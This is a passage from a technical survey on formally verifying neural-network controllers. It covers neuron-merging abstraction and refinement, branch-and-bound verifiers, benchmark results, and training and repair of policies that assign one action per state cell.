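| (1, 1) | 3 | 12 | 4 |

The solver checks the fully merged network and may return the input (1, 1), where the output is 12. The program then evaluates the original network on that input and gets 3, so the counterexample is spurious. This test needs only one evaluation of the original network because the counterexample is a single input rather than a path.

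To choose a neuron to split off, the program compares each original neuron with the merged one. It multiplies the difference between their values on the spurious input by the difference between their incoming weights, using the input where the weights differ most. At (1, 1), the merged neuron has the value 4:

- h₁ has the value 2, and its weights differ by at most 2, so its score is 2 × 2 = 4.
- h₂ has the value 1, and its weights differ by at most 2, so its score is 3 × 2 = 6.
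- h₃ has the value 0, and its weights differ by at most 4, so its score is 4 × 4 = 16.

The program splits off h₃, which leaves

y'' = 2 · ReLU(3p − q) + ReLU(q − p).

This output never exceeds 6, so the property holds for the original network, and the proof needed two neurons instead of three.

The program may need several splits to remove the spurious input. The loop must end because there are finitely many neurons to split off. In the worst case, it restores every copy, and the final network is up to four times as large as the original.

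### The ACAS Xu experiments of 2019

Elboher and colleagues compared Marabou with and without merging, allowing 20 hours per query. The first 90 queries checked two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The other 900 were robustness queries, which test whether a small change in the inputs can lead to a different advisory.

| Queries | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with merging | Median time, Marabou alone | Median time, with merging |
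|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on properties | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 on robustness | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

The medians include only queries that both versions solved, so they leave out every robustness query on which merging ran out of time. Merging helped most on the hard queries. On the robustness queries, it was usually much faster but solved 88 fewer than the version without merging.

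The final networks averaged 104 neurons for the robustness queries and 385 for the 90 property queries, compared with 310 in the original networks, counting inputs and outputs. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the larger networks were still easier to check because many of the original neurons remained merged.

They also tried stopping the initial merging as soon as the property failed on a set of sample inputs. They expected this to save refinement steps, but merging as far as possible was almost always faster.

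### Later ways to refine

The 2019 method starts the solver from scratch after each refinement. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, reuse part of the earlier search. The solver, Marabou, assumes that a neuron is on or off, then looks for a violation under that assumption. Suppose it finds no violation with a merged neuron on and only a spurious one with it off, and the program then splits the neuron in two. If raising the values of these neurons raises the output, the solver can skip every case where both parts are on.

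The merged neuron is on whenever either of its parts is on, and the merged network's output is at least as high as the refined network's, so the earlier search would have found any violation with both parts on. The same argument rules out a violation with only one part on, although the program records only the weaker rule about both parts. The solver may apply the rule only in branches where its assumptions about the other neurons match those of the earlier search and where it has also fixed all the neurons in later layers in a particular way.

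On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, reuse reduced timeouts from 125 to 102. The bookkeeping took 82 seconds of an average 885-second run. Reuse also requires changes inside the solver, whereas the 2019 method works with any unmodified complete verifier.

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, adjust the threshold as well as the network. In their example, an input x lies between 20 and 21, the output is

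3 · ReLU(10x) + 4 · ReLU(x),

and it must not exceed 800. The output is at most 714, so the property holds. But merging the two neurons gives 7 · ReLU(10x), which ranges from 1,400 to 1,470. Since the merged output is at least 1,400 and the original at most 714, the merged output is always at least 686 higher. The program can therefore raise the threshold for the merged network by 686, to 1,486, and the proof succeeds.

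However, the bound of 714 already proves the property without a merged network, and the same is true in general. Let U be the upper bound on the original output and L the lower bound on the merged output. The raised threshold is c + L − U. If the merged output never exceeds it, then

L ≤ c + L − U, and therefore U ≤ c.

So whenever a proof uses a raised threshold, the bound U would have been enough on its own.

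On ACAS Xu and three networks that recognise handwritten digits, the new version finished 2,674 queries and the earlier method finished 1,618. Much of this gain may come from queries that the program could have settled by comparing U with c. On one of the digit networks, the new version finished fewer queries than the earlier method, 529 compared with 595.

Another weakness of the 2019 method is that a split may not rule out the spurious input. In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) designed a refinement that rules it out. They report that their approach reduced the running time of existing verifiers by up to 86.3% and was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the most similar earlier method.

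Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted the idea to networks that process images with small filters. Their program removes connections instead of merging neurons, while still over-approximating the original problem, and restores connections if the result is too coarse.

Some networks use an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), instead of ReLU. A linear constraint solver cannot represent this curve exactly, but a program can enclose it in rectangles. For z between −4 and 4, one rectangle allows any output from 0.018 to 0.982. A spurious counterexample might then use the output 0.9 at z = −1, where the true value is 0.27. Splitting the rectangle at z = 0 limits the left half to outputs of at most 0.5, which rules out the counterexample. A program can refine lazily by splitting rectangles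 only for neurons where a counterexample uses a wrong value. Pulina and Tacchella used rectangles in 2010, but according to Elboher and colleagues, their method refined the rectangles arbitrarily and could handle only a few dozen neurons.

CORA, a toolbox that also analyses closed loops, merges neurons in a different way, which Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, explain in detail. It first bounds each neuron's value over the given inputs. It then removes neurons with similar bounds and adds an interval to the next layer that covers everything they could have contributed. Suppose two neurons have values in [2.0, 2.2] and [2.1, 2.3], and feed a later neuron with weights 1 and −1. Their joint contribution lies in

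[2.0 − 2.3, 2.2 − 2.1] = [−0.3, 0.1],

so CORA can remove both and add this interval to the later neuron's bias. This needs no copies of neurons and also works for sigmoids. But the smaller network is valid only for the inputs that CORA used to compute the bounds, so a new region requires a new abstraction. If the neurons' bounds are wide, the added intervals are wide too, and false alarms become more likely.

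### Checkable proofs and explanations

Verifiers are complicated programs and can contain bugs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the reported input, but a separate program needs a proof to check a claim of safety.

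Marabou can produce such proofs, but they grow with the number of cases it considers, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. A proof about a smaller network should be shorter. It also has to show that the smaller network over-approximates the original one, which existing proof-producing verifiers could not do. Elboher and colleagues therefore propose a proof in two parts:

1. The property holds for the abstract network.
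2. If it holds for the abstract network, it holds for the original.

They use Marabou for the first part and give a method for the second, based on CORA's merging. To save time, their algorithm first searches without recording a proof, and produces one only after it has found the abstract network safe. They describe this as work in progress and have not yet evaluated how much shorter the proofs become. The competition's organisers call such proofs a long-term requirement for claims of safety.

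Abstraction can also help explain individual decisions. One kind of provable explanation is a set of inputs whose values determine the decision, whatever the other inputs are. Suppose an ACAS Xu network advises a left turn, and an engineer suspects that the other aircraft's distance and direction alone determine this. A verifier can fix those two inputs, let the rest vary, and check whether the network can choose a different advisory. If an abstract network that over-approximates the original can't, neither can the original, and the explanation is correct. If only the abstract network can, the program refines that network and tries again. Finding a small set of inputs requires many such queries, so time saved on each one can add up. Cohen and colleagues list explainability among the existing applications of Marabou.

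### Comparison with branch and bound

The best verifiers today keep all the neurons and compute bounds on their values. The leading one, alpha-beta-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe, combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

In the example with three neurons, the input of h₁ ranges from −1 to 3. Over this range, ReLU(z) lies below the straight line 3(z + 1)/4. Similar lines for the other two neurons give

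y ≤ (37p − 11q + 23)/12.

The right side is largest at p = 1 and q = 0, where it equals 5, the true maximum. Without any merging or splitting, this proves that y never exceeds 7. The bound is exact because all three lines touch their ReLUs at that corner. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up from layer to layer.

The α and β in the tool's name refer to two ways of tightening the bounds. For a neuron that may be on or off, the tool uses αz as a lower bound on ReLU(z), where α can be any value from 0 to 1, and adjusts these slopes step by step to improve the final bound. The β part handles splits on neurons, where the tool assumes that a neuron is on in one case and off in the other and includes these assumptions when it computes the bounds. For networks with few inputs, such as many controllers, it can split the input region instead. In control problems, it typically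 first searches for a violation with a fast gradient-based attack, then tries the bounds without splitting, and starts branch and bound only if both fail.

Network abstraction by merging neurons and branch and bound both start with an over-approximation and add detail when the result is inconclusive. Splitting a merged neuron changes the network for every input, so the solver has to check the whole region again. Branch and bound refines only the cases that are still open, without rechecking those it has proved.

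At the 2026 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Elboher and colleagues drew their 90 queries from the same list of properties and solved 58 of them with a limit of 20 hours. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since the three competition tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

Alpha-beta-CROWN came first in the main track, solving 3,164 of 3,373 queries. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool, and it also relies on bounds and branch and bound. CORA came sixth, and its competition entry splits inputs and neurons. Marabou did not take part.

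None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions merging neurons, so the competition shows that branch and bound works very well without merging but does not test whether merging would improve it. A program could merge neurons first and then pass the smaller network to alpha-beta-CROWN. There is room for improvement on some problems. Of 60 queries about image classifiers, chosen partly because earlier runs had timed out on them, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38 and no other tool solved more than 33.

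### From one decision to a closed loop

All these methods verify properties of a single evaluation of a network. Using a merged network as the policy in a closed loop raises two further problems.

A merged network bounds the original network's output only from above. If the output is a continuous action, such as the force applied to a cart, the verifier also needs a second merged network whose output is never higher than the original's. The true action then lies between the two outputs.

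The second problem is that errors can accumulate. In the one-neuron system, where x' = x + u and u = −ReLU(x), suppose that two simplified networks bound u to within 0.1 on either side. From a start state between 0 and 1, the true next state is 0, but the bounds allow −0.1. The true system would stay at −0.1, but the bounds allow −0.2 after the second step and −0.3 after the third. Since −0.3 is unsafe, an error that is harmless in one decision can cause a false alarm after three.

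Merging fits more easily into the edge queries of policy predicate abstraction. Each query concerns a single decision, because only one of its four conditions involves the network's output, which must select the operator's action. The other three concern the current state, which is the network's input. If a suitable merged network cannot select the action, there is no edge. If it can, the program evaluates the original network at the state the solver found. The edge is real if the original also selects the action there. Otherwise, the program can refine the merged network or keep the extra edge. With the 2019 merging method, one merged network per action could serve all cells, because the inequality between the two outputs does not depend on the cell. The fourfold copying would be a disadvantage for small policies, such as the networks with 128 hidden neurons that Vinzent and colleagues tested.

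Branch-and-bound tools already verify closed loops, and Li and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is to bound the next state, use that bound as the new input region, and repeat. This method covers a fixed number of steps, and the bounds can loosen with each step.

The other way can prove safety for all time by checking a single step. It requires a region that contains the start states, avoids the unsafe ones and maps into itself, like the round cell in the rotating system. Checking that the region maps into itself takes only one copy of the policy, one copy of the dynamics and a function, possibly another neural network, that describes the region. But someone has to find the region first, and the check may fail only because the region was a poor choice.

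The 2026 competition included a benchmark of this kind, called cersyve, with control tasks that have two to six state variables. Its creators combined the policy, the dynamics and the description of the region into a single network, so verifiers could treat it like any other query. Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck each solved all 12 instances, proving six and finding violations in the other six. Another benchmark tests whether neural controllers are stable, meaning that they bring a system back to a target state. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 of its queries, and no other tool solved more than nine.

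## Training and repairing policies on abstract cells

The methods described so far start with a trained network and bound it, query it with a solver or simplify it. A designer can avoid most of this work by building the policy to choose one action per cell. Evaluating the network once then gives the action for every state in the cell, so the verifier only has to bound the dynamics.

### One action per cell

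*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) combines this idea with CEGAR. Its policies take as input the bounds of the cell that contains the state, rather than the exact state. For a car described by its position and velocity, the network therefore has four inputs instead of two: the lowest and highest position in the cell, and the lowest and highest velocity. All states in a cell produce the same inputs, so they all get the same action, whatever the network's size or activation functions.

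The one-neuron system, with x' = x + u, start states from 0 to 1 and unsafe states at or below −0.3, shows what changes. Its original policy moves every positive state exactly to 0, which a policy with one action per cell cannot do. On the cell [kw, (k+1)w), the action that brings all states closest to 0 subtracts the midpoint:

u = −(k + ½)w, so x' lies in [−w/2, w/2).

Let the action for negative states be 0, as before. Because u is constant on each cell, the analysis cannot lose any link between state and action, and the range for x' is exact.

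| Width w | States after one step | Result on the cell graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.5, 0.5) | real violation |
| 0.5 | [−0.25, 0.25) | false alarm |
| 0.25 | [−0.125, 0.125) | proof of safety |

At width 1, the start state 0 moves to −0.5, which is a real violation. In ordinary CEGAR, splitting cells cannot remove a real violation, because the policy stays the same. Here, smaller cells give the policy finer control, so splitting and retraining can remove real violations as well as false alarms. At width 0.5, no run goes below −0.25, but the graph records only that the cell [−0.5, 0) is reachable, and this cell contains unsafe states.

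### From training to a transition graph

Each training step in Trainify works as follows:

1. Look up the cell that contains the current state.
2. Give the cell's bounds to the network, which returns an action.
3. Apply this action to the exact state and record the reward.
4. Update the network's weights with a standard algorithm, such as deep Q-learning.

The simulation still follows exact states, so the reward measures performance on the real task. Because cells can differ in size after refinement, the program finds them with a search tree.

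After training, the program builds the graph of cells outwards from the start cell. For each cell, it evaluates the network once and computes a box containing the next states. A model checker then tests the graph against temporal logic properties, which can express safety as well as goals such as "the car eventually reaches the hilltop".

In mountain car, with position p, velocity v and push u, one step is

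p' = p + v, v' = v + u − 0.0025 cos(3p).

Take the cell with p from 0 to 0.2 and v from 0 to 0.02, and suppose the network chooses u = 0.001. The new position lies between 0 and 0.22. As p rises from 0 to 0.2, cos(3p) falls from 1 to about 0.825, so the velocity bounds are

- lowest: 0 + 0.001 − 0.0025 × 1 = −0.0015,
- highest: 0.02 + 0.001 − 0.0025 × 0.825 ≈ 0.0189.

Jin and colleagues print a different velocity interval for this step, from −0.0035 to 0.0165. Those values would result from a push of −0.001 with the cosine fixed at 1. The printed interval leaves out real successors, such as the one with velocity 0.0189, so a graph built from it could lack a real transition.

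In this example the slip is harmless if the neighbouring cells have the same size, because both intervals then touch the same two velocity ranges and the cell gets four edges either way. All four edges are real. Even the least likely one, to a higher position range with a negative velocity, occurs when the car starts at p = 0.1995 with v = 0.0008 and moves to about p = 0.2003 with v = −0.0003.

Trainify computes these bounds by using SciPy, a general numerical library, to find the highest and lowest value of each variable. A numerical optimiser can stop at a local maximum and return a bound that is too low, which again could remove a real edge. The formula above is simple enough to check by hand, but for more complicated dynamics a strict proof needs guaranteed bounds.

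For large graphs, Trainify merges cells that agree on every variable in the property. If the property involves only position, all velocities at a given position become one abstract state. This is sound because merging keeps every path, but it can also create false ones. Because the car rocks back and forth, the merged graph contains a loop between two position ranges, which an abstract car can follow forever without reaching the top. Merging is therefore better suited to proving that the car stays within a position limit than to proving that it reaches the top.

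### Splitting cells without testing the counterexample

When a property fails, the model checker returns cells where it fails. Trainify halves them along the variables that the property mentions, then resumes training on the finer cells. If the property requires the car to eventually reach position 0.45, the example cell is split into one cell with positions from 0 to 0.1 and another with positions from 0.1 to 0.2. Both keep the full velocity range.

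This rule limits the number of new cells, but it can omit a cut required for the proof. In the example, the slowest car in the cell has velocity 0, so the successor box always begins at the cell's own lowest position. The box also includes positive velocities up to 0.0189, so it overlaps the cell however narrow the cell becomes in position. This overlap creates an edge from the cell to itself, which blocks the proof, as in Peper and colleagues' mountain-car trial. Only a cut in velocity could remove the edge, so proving that the car arrives requires a first grid that is already fine enough in velocity wherever the policy takes the car.

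Trainify also skips the CEGAR step that tests whether a counterexample is real. Jin and colleagues explain that they would need to know which start state leads to the failed cell, which the abstraction hides. However, the standard test follows the whole set of start states along the path, so it does not need to identify one. Because each cell has one action, the test would require bounds on the dynamics but no analysis of the network.

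A false alarm calls for smaller cells and a real violation calls for a different policy. Trainify changes both in every round, so it can skip testing which of the two it has found. It may therefore split cells and retrain when a better bound on the existing policy would have been enough. Jin and colleagues accept these extra rounds and argue that the finer cells improve the policy's performance. Trainify also never reports that a policy is unsafe. If verification keeps failing, the user cannot tell whether the policies are bad or the cells are too coarse.

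Retraining can also add unsafe paths to the abstraction. If the program only halved a failed cell and kept the old action in both halves, the image of each half would lie inside the image of the old cell. Every path in the new graph would then match a path in the old one, so the abstraction could only improve. But all cells share the network's weights, so further training can change the action in a distant cell that caused no trouble before, and that cell may now have an edge to an unsafe state. The new graph is then no longer a refinement of the old one, and the usual argument that each round makes progress fails.

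Splitting a cell keeps every existing policy available, because both halves can use the original cell's action. However, training is not guaranteed to find a safe policy, even if one exists.

### Rewards and noise

Trainify's loop ended with a proof in all 16 combinations of network and property that Jin and colleagues tested, across six small control tasks. Some of these proofs, such as those for cart-pole, cover only a fixed number of steps. Jin and colleagues report the average time per round but not the number of rounds, so the total retraining time is unclear.

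They also trained ordinary networks of the same size with the same algorithms, and compared the average reward over 100 runs:

| Task (hidden layers × neurons) | Trainify | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (2 × 16) | −112 | −116 |
| Mountain car (2 × 200) | −110 | −111 |
| Pendulum (3 × 128) | −131 | −133 |
| Cart-pole (3 × 64) | 500 | 500 |
| B1 (2 × 20) | −120 | −120 |
| B1 (2 × 100) | −117 | −118 |
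| B2 (2 × 20) | −29 | −26 |
| B2 (2 × 100) | −27 | −24 |
| Tora (3 × 100) | 50 | 50 |
| Tora (3 × 200) | 50 | 50 |

B1 and B2 are standard problems with two state variables in which the policy steers towards a target region. In Tora, the policy steadies a cart on a spring. Trainify's policies earned less reward than the ordinary policies only on B2, where the ordinary policies sometimes missed the target. Simulations of the ordinary policies on B2 found 27 failures with the smaller network and 23 with the larger one, while simulations of Trainify's policies found none.

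To test robustness, Jin and colleagues added random noise to the state that the policy reads, at 200 levels with 20 runs each. Within a moderate range of noise, the rewards of Trainify's policies fell more slowly than those of the ordinary ones. Jin and colleagues say this is because a small error usually leaves the state in the same cell, so the action stays the same. Larger cells made the policies more robust.

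This is an average effect. Near the edge of a cell, even a tiny error can move the reading into the next cell, where the action may be very different. The safety proofs assume exact readings, so they do not cover such errors. To cover them, the graph would need edges for every action the policy might choose after a wrong reading.

### Putting the cells inside the network

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, moved the cells into the network itself. They insert an abstraction layer directly after the input. For each state variable, this layer has two neurons that round the value down and up to the edges of its cell. If a variable x starts at L and its cells have width d, the two outputs are

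L + d⌊(x − L)/d⌋ and L + d⌊(x − L)/d⌋ + d,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With cells of width 0.1, for example, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes the four numbers 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Training leaves the layer's weights fixed and adjusts the rest of the network as usual. Existing training programs therefore need no other changes. Across seven tasks, the extra layer added between 0.8 and 7.6 seconds to training times of up to about a minute, and the rewards stayed comparable.

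Their verification tool, BBReach, treats the trained network as a black box. It never examines weights or neurons. From a box of possible states, it computes the next step as follows:

1. Cut the box along the cell edges, so that each piece lies in one cell.
2. Evaluate the network at any one state in each piece. The result is the action for the whole piece.
3. Bound the states that each piece can reach under its action.
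4. Merge boxes that lie close together.

Suppose the current box is [0.15, 0.25] in x₁ and [0.15, 0.3] in x₂. Cells of width 0.1 divide it into four pieces, one of which is [0.15, 0.2] in x₁ and [0.2, 0.3] in x₂. If the dynamics are ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³ and ẋ₂ = u, the action u = 0.5 moves this piece in 0.1 seconds into the box [0.172, 0.232] in x₁ and [0.25, 0.35] in x₂. BBReach computes such bounds with Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with a guaranteed limit on its error.

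BBReach carries forward only the part of a cell that the system can reach, whereas Trainify's graph continues from the whole cell. This difference removes the false alarm in the one-neuron system at width 0.5. After one step, BBReach has the range [−0.25, 0.25). From there, the negative states stay where they are and the others move into [−0.25, 0), so no state reaches −0.3. Trainify's graph would continue with all of [−0.5, 0).

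Each step may cut the kept pieces again, so their number can grow exponentially. Merging prevents this by replacing nearby boxes with the smallest box that contains them. Tian and colleagues give an example with four boxes and a distance limit of 0.02. Merging [0.08, 0.16] × [0.3, 0.4] with [0.17, 0.25] × [0.32, 0.42] gives [0.08, 0.25] × [0.3, 0.42], whose area is about 28% larger than that of the two boxes together. The other two boxes are also close to each other, and BBReach merges them separately. A single box around all four would have more than twice the area of the two merged ones. Merging is sound because the new box contains the old ones. In the experiments, the number of boxes stayed small and steady with merging but rose rapidly without it.

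BBReach proved that the policy reaches its goal and avoids the unsafe region in all 28 cases tested, with two to six state variables. But it uses a fixed, uniform grid and has no refinement loop. If a proof fails, the user must choose another grid and train a new policy, or change the existing policy.

### Searching backwards for a safe action

A policy that leads to an unsafe state cannot be proved safe, even with perfect bounds. It has to be changed, often in the actions it takes well before the failure. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, by Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, introduces a procedure for this called ReachECO. It works on policies that choose one action per cell and uses its own version of BBReach to find failures.

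Their adaptive cruise control task (ACC) shows why timing matters. A car follows another that drives at constant speed, and the policy acts every 0.1 seconds. Full braking cuts the closing speed by 100 metres per second every second, far more than a real car can manage. Suppose the gap is 11 metres and is closing at 40 metres per second. If the policy does nothing for one step, the gap shrinks to 7 metres. Bringing the closing speed to zero takes 40²/(2 × 100) = 8 metres, so a crash is now unavoidable. Even with full braking from then on, the gap shrinks to 3.5 metres, then 1 metre, and the cars collide during the third braking step.

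For this run, the backward search would proceed as follows:

- At 1 metre, no action avoids a collision in the next step.
- At 3.5 metres, no action leads to two safe steps.
- At 7 metres, no action leads to three safe steps.
- At 11 metres, full braking gives gaps of 7.5, 5, 3.5 and 3 metres, and the gap then stops closing.

The repair is therefore to brake at 11 metres, although braking was already the right action in all the later states. ReachECO makes this kind of repair on boxes instead of single states. Each action may lead to any of several boxes, so it must find a safe action for every one of them and for all their successors.

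Along the way, the program can learn parts of the losing set, the states from which no permitted actions can avoid a violation. It adds a box to this set if every permitted action leads only to losing states. Later searches can then stop when they reach the losing set, without following each run to the violation.

Repairs for different failures may conflict because the policy can choose only one action for each cell. For example, one box may require steering left around an obstacle, while another box in the same cell requires steering right. ReachECO therefore stores all the safe continuations it found for each failure, and a constraint solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies every requirement, prioritizing solutions close to the original policy. If there is no solution, ReachECO moves a conflicting requirement one step further back and searches again.

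After a repair, the program repeats the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect. It also checks for some false alarms. When a merged box fails, the program recomputes the step without merging. If the failure disappears, it stops merging at that place and does not change the policy. It also divides the time between two actions more finely before it accepts a failure in that interval. But it never splits the policy's cells. If a false alarm has another cause, such as loose bounds on the dynamics, the program changes the policy in a way that the real system may not need.

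### What the repair guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three properties of their procedure:

- If ReachECO returns a repaired policy, that policy is safe for the stated number of steps. If the reachable set stops growing, it is safe for all time.
- The procedure always ends, either with such a policy or with the answer "unknown".
- If the search tries every action, and some policy on the same cells passes the verifier's checks, ReachECO finds a safe policy.

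The last guarantee is relative to the verifier. A safe policy may exist that the program cannot prove safe because its bounds are too loose, and a finer grid might allow a repair that the existing cells do not. The guarantee also depends on the constraint solver finding a solution whenever one exists. Kresse and colleagues describe the full search over all actions as largely an aspiration, because there may be too many actions to try. In their experiments, the program tries a chosen selection.

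The proof of termination relies on a fixed grid and a finite list of actions, which together allow only finitely many policies. Each failure adds a requirement that the current policy violates. ReachECO sometimes drops older requirements to resolve a conflict, but it never drops those that already reach back to the start states, which is enough to keep it from cycling through the same policies forever. Fine-tuning a network on counterexamples has no such guarantee, because a later update can undo an earlier correction.

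The tested policies are differentiable weightless controllers, which consist mainly of small look-up tables instead of ordinary neurons. Training uses gradients as usual, but the finished policy is an exact digital circuit. ReachECO adds a circuit that detects the repaired cells and applies a stored correction to the policy's output there. The correction is zero in all other cells, so the policy's actions there stay exactly the same.

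### Three repaired tasks

On ACC, ReachECO repaired all five trained policies and proved them safe for all time. Before the repair, 12% to 33% of 1,000 simulated runs ended in a collision, depending on the policy. Afterwards none did, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. For approaching cars within 100 metres, the start states covered about 96% of the region in which a crash was still avoidable.

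Knowledge of the losing set made a large difference to the running time. With start distances of up to 30 metres, the average times were:

| What the program uses | Time for repair and proof |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe set | 163 s |
| Losing states learned during the search | 29 s |
| Losing states computed in advance | 11 s |
| Losing states learned during the search, full braking as the only repair | 5 s |
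| The exact losing set | 3 s |

At 100 metres, the general search over 11 actions became infeasible because it had to look 11 or more steps ahead. The version that tried only full braking took 19 seconds, but it depends on a person already knowing that braking is the right response.

Kresse and colleagues also compared local repair with retraining. They trained the same kind of policy to brake in the failed states, and included 100,000 examples of its old safe behaviour to limit other changes. This also led to a proof, but retraining changed the action in 97% of states, compared with 8% for ReachECO when both used the exact losing set. The average change was nine times as large. This supports the concern about Trainify's loop, because even training that aims to preserve old behaviour can alter the policy almost everywhere.

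In Docking2D, a spacecraft must approach a docking point, and its speed limit falls as it gets closer. The system has four state variables, and the analysis needed more than 850 steps before every run had docked. ReachECO proved all three policies safe, in 15 to 65 minutes each. To find repairs, it used a simple backup controller that steers towards the dock at low speed.

- The first policy had no failures in simulation, but ReachECO still had to change five cells before the proof succeeded.
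- The second policy needed no changes. It did fail in about 4% of simulated runs that began farther away, outside the start set of the proof.
- The third policy was safe in only 76% of runs from the start set. ReachECO changed 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000.

A small change in behaviour can require a large circuit. The patch for the third policy contains about 6,400 look-up tables, while the two trained layers of the original policy contain 2,048. A simpler method, which patches every cell from which a single step might violate the speed limit, would have needed about 120,000 tables. The forward analysis avoids most of these patches because it shows which cells the policy can reach.

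In Car2D, a car steers past two obstacles. The original policy had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and completed the proof in 42 seconds. The simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the possible failures found there may be either rare events that the simulations missed or false alarms from loose bounds.

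### Training from the states that lead to failure

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses counterexamples to choose where further training should begin. Its policies are decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to single variables. Each final branch covers a box-shaped cell of states and assigns one action to it. Trainify policies also assign one action to each cell, but in VESPA the cell boundaries are set by training.

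The verifier follows the reachable states forward until some of them violate the property. The program then traces these states back through the recorded actions, by 10 steps in cart-pole and by up to 200 in mountain car. Half of the new training runs begin in the resulting regions, and the other half begin from normal start states. This trains the policy in situations where it can still avoid the failure. In cart-pole, the program keeps the new policy only if the verifier's proof covers at least as many steps as before. In mountain car, the new policy must be fully safe or have a proof for a larger share of start regions than before.

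To measure the value of the counterexamples, König and colleagues ran the same loop with normal start states only:

| Result | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: average reward | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: runs with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
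| Mountain car: average reward | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Most of the improvement also occurred without counterexamples, from more training and a check after each round. The clearest benefit of counterexamples was speed. On cart-pole, two rounds with them achieved about as much as ten without. No cart-pole policy reached the full 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples ended because the verifier ran out of memory. Cart-pole reward may have fallen partly because training runs ended at step 200, while the reward counted up to 500 steps.

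False alarms seem to have had little effect on the mountain-car results, since 98.6% of the start regions without a proof contained a real run that missed the goal. On cart-pole, one tree with an almost perfect reward failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled start states, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the problem.

VESPA is not guaranteed to eventually find a safe policy. Its rule for accepting new policies prevents the verified result from getting worse, but training may stop producing better policies. But VESPA can change the whole policy to suit the task, while ReachECO can only replace actions in existing cells. VESPA also needs no list of possible repairs, because training finds the new actions.

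### The price of constant actions

A policy with one action per cell loses precision. In the one-neuron system, a policy with cells of width w can miss 0 by w/2, so staying within 0.01 of the target requires cells of width 0.02, or 50 cells between 0 and 1. The action also jumps at each cell edge, which may be unsuitable for a machine that needs smooth control. Trainify can limit the number of cells by splitting only those that fail. BBReach's uniform grid must be equally fine everywhere, and Tian and colleagues found that very small cells greatly increased its running time.

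The size of the network hardly affects verification time. Trainify took 27 seconds per round to check whether the mountain car reaches the top when each hidden layer had 16 neurons, and 29 seconds when each had 200. The number of state variables matters much more. On cart-pole, which has four, verification took 3,266 seconds per round.

The reward results suggest that constant actions reduce reward only slightly on small tasks, and they may also be good enough for much harder ones. Kresse and colleagues cite earlier work in which weightless controllers performed about as well as ordinary networks on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot with many joints. But the largest system in the BBReach experiments has six state variables, and those in the ReachECO experiments have at most four. Policies of this kind can therefore learn tasks that are far too large for these methods to verify.

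## Comparison with reachability tools

Most tools that verify ordinary neural controllers with continuous states compute sets of reachable states instead of building a graph of cells. They take the whole set of start states, compute a set that contains every possible next state, and repeat this for each control step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for the steps computed. BBReach also works this way, but it requires a policy with one action per cell. The other tools accept ordinary networks, so they must also bound the network's output over each set.

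### Describing a set of states

The tools differ mainly in how they represent sets. A box is the simplest representation, but it loses all dependencies between variables. A zonotope keeps some of them. It is the set of all points obtained by adding to a centre a fixed list of vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1.

In the one-neuron system, where x' = x − ReLU(x), let x range from −1 to 1 and write x = α. The neuron may be on or off, so the tool encloses it in a band around a straight line:

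ReLU(x) = 0.25 + 0.5α + 0.25β.

The new factor β, also between −1 and 1, stands for the approximation error. The next state is

x' = α − (0.25 + 0.5α + 0.25β) = −0.25 + 0.5α − 0.25β,

which ranges from −1 to 0.5. The true range is −1 to 0, and separate bounds on x and the action would give −2 to 1. Every neuron that may be on or off adds another factor. To keep the list short, tools regularly replace many small factors with a few larger ones, which makes the set slightly larger.

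A polynomial zonotope also allows products of factors. With x = α, it can represent the curve (x, x²) exactly as (α, α²), while a zonotope can only enclose the curve in a flat-sided shape. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) points out that polynomial dynamics map one polynomial zonotope exactly to another. A sigmoid does not, so the tool has to replace it with a polynomial and add a bound on the error.

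A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and a remainder interval. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, sin x differs from x by at most 0.021, so x with a remainder of ±0.021 is a Taylor model of sin x. A tool can write each state variable as a polynomial in the start state, which preserves the dependencies between variables over many steps. These polynomials get long in high dimensions. A cubic polynomial has up to 35 terms in four variables and 455 in twelve.

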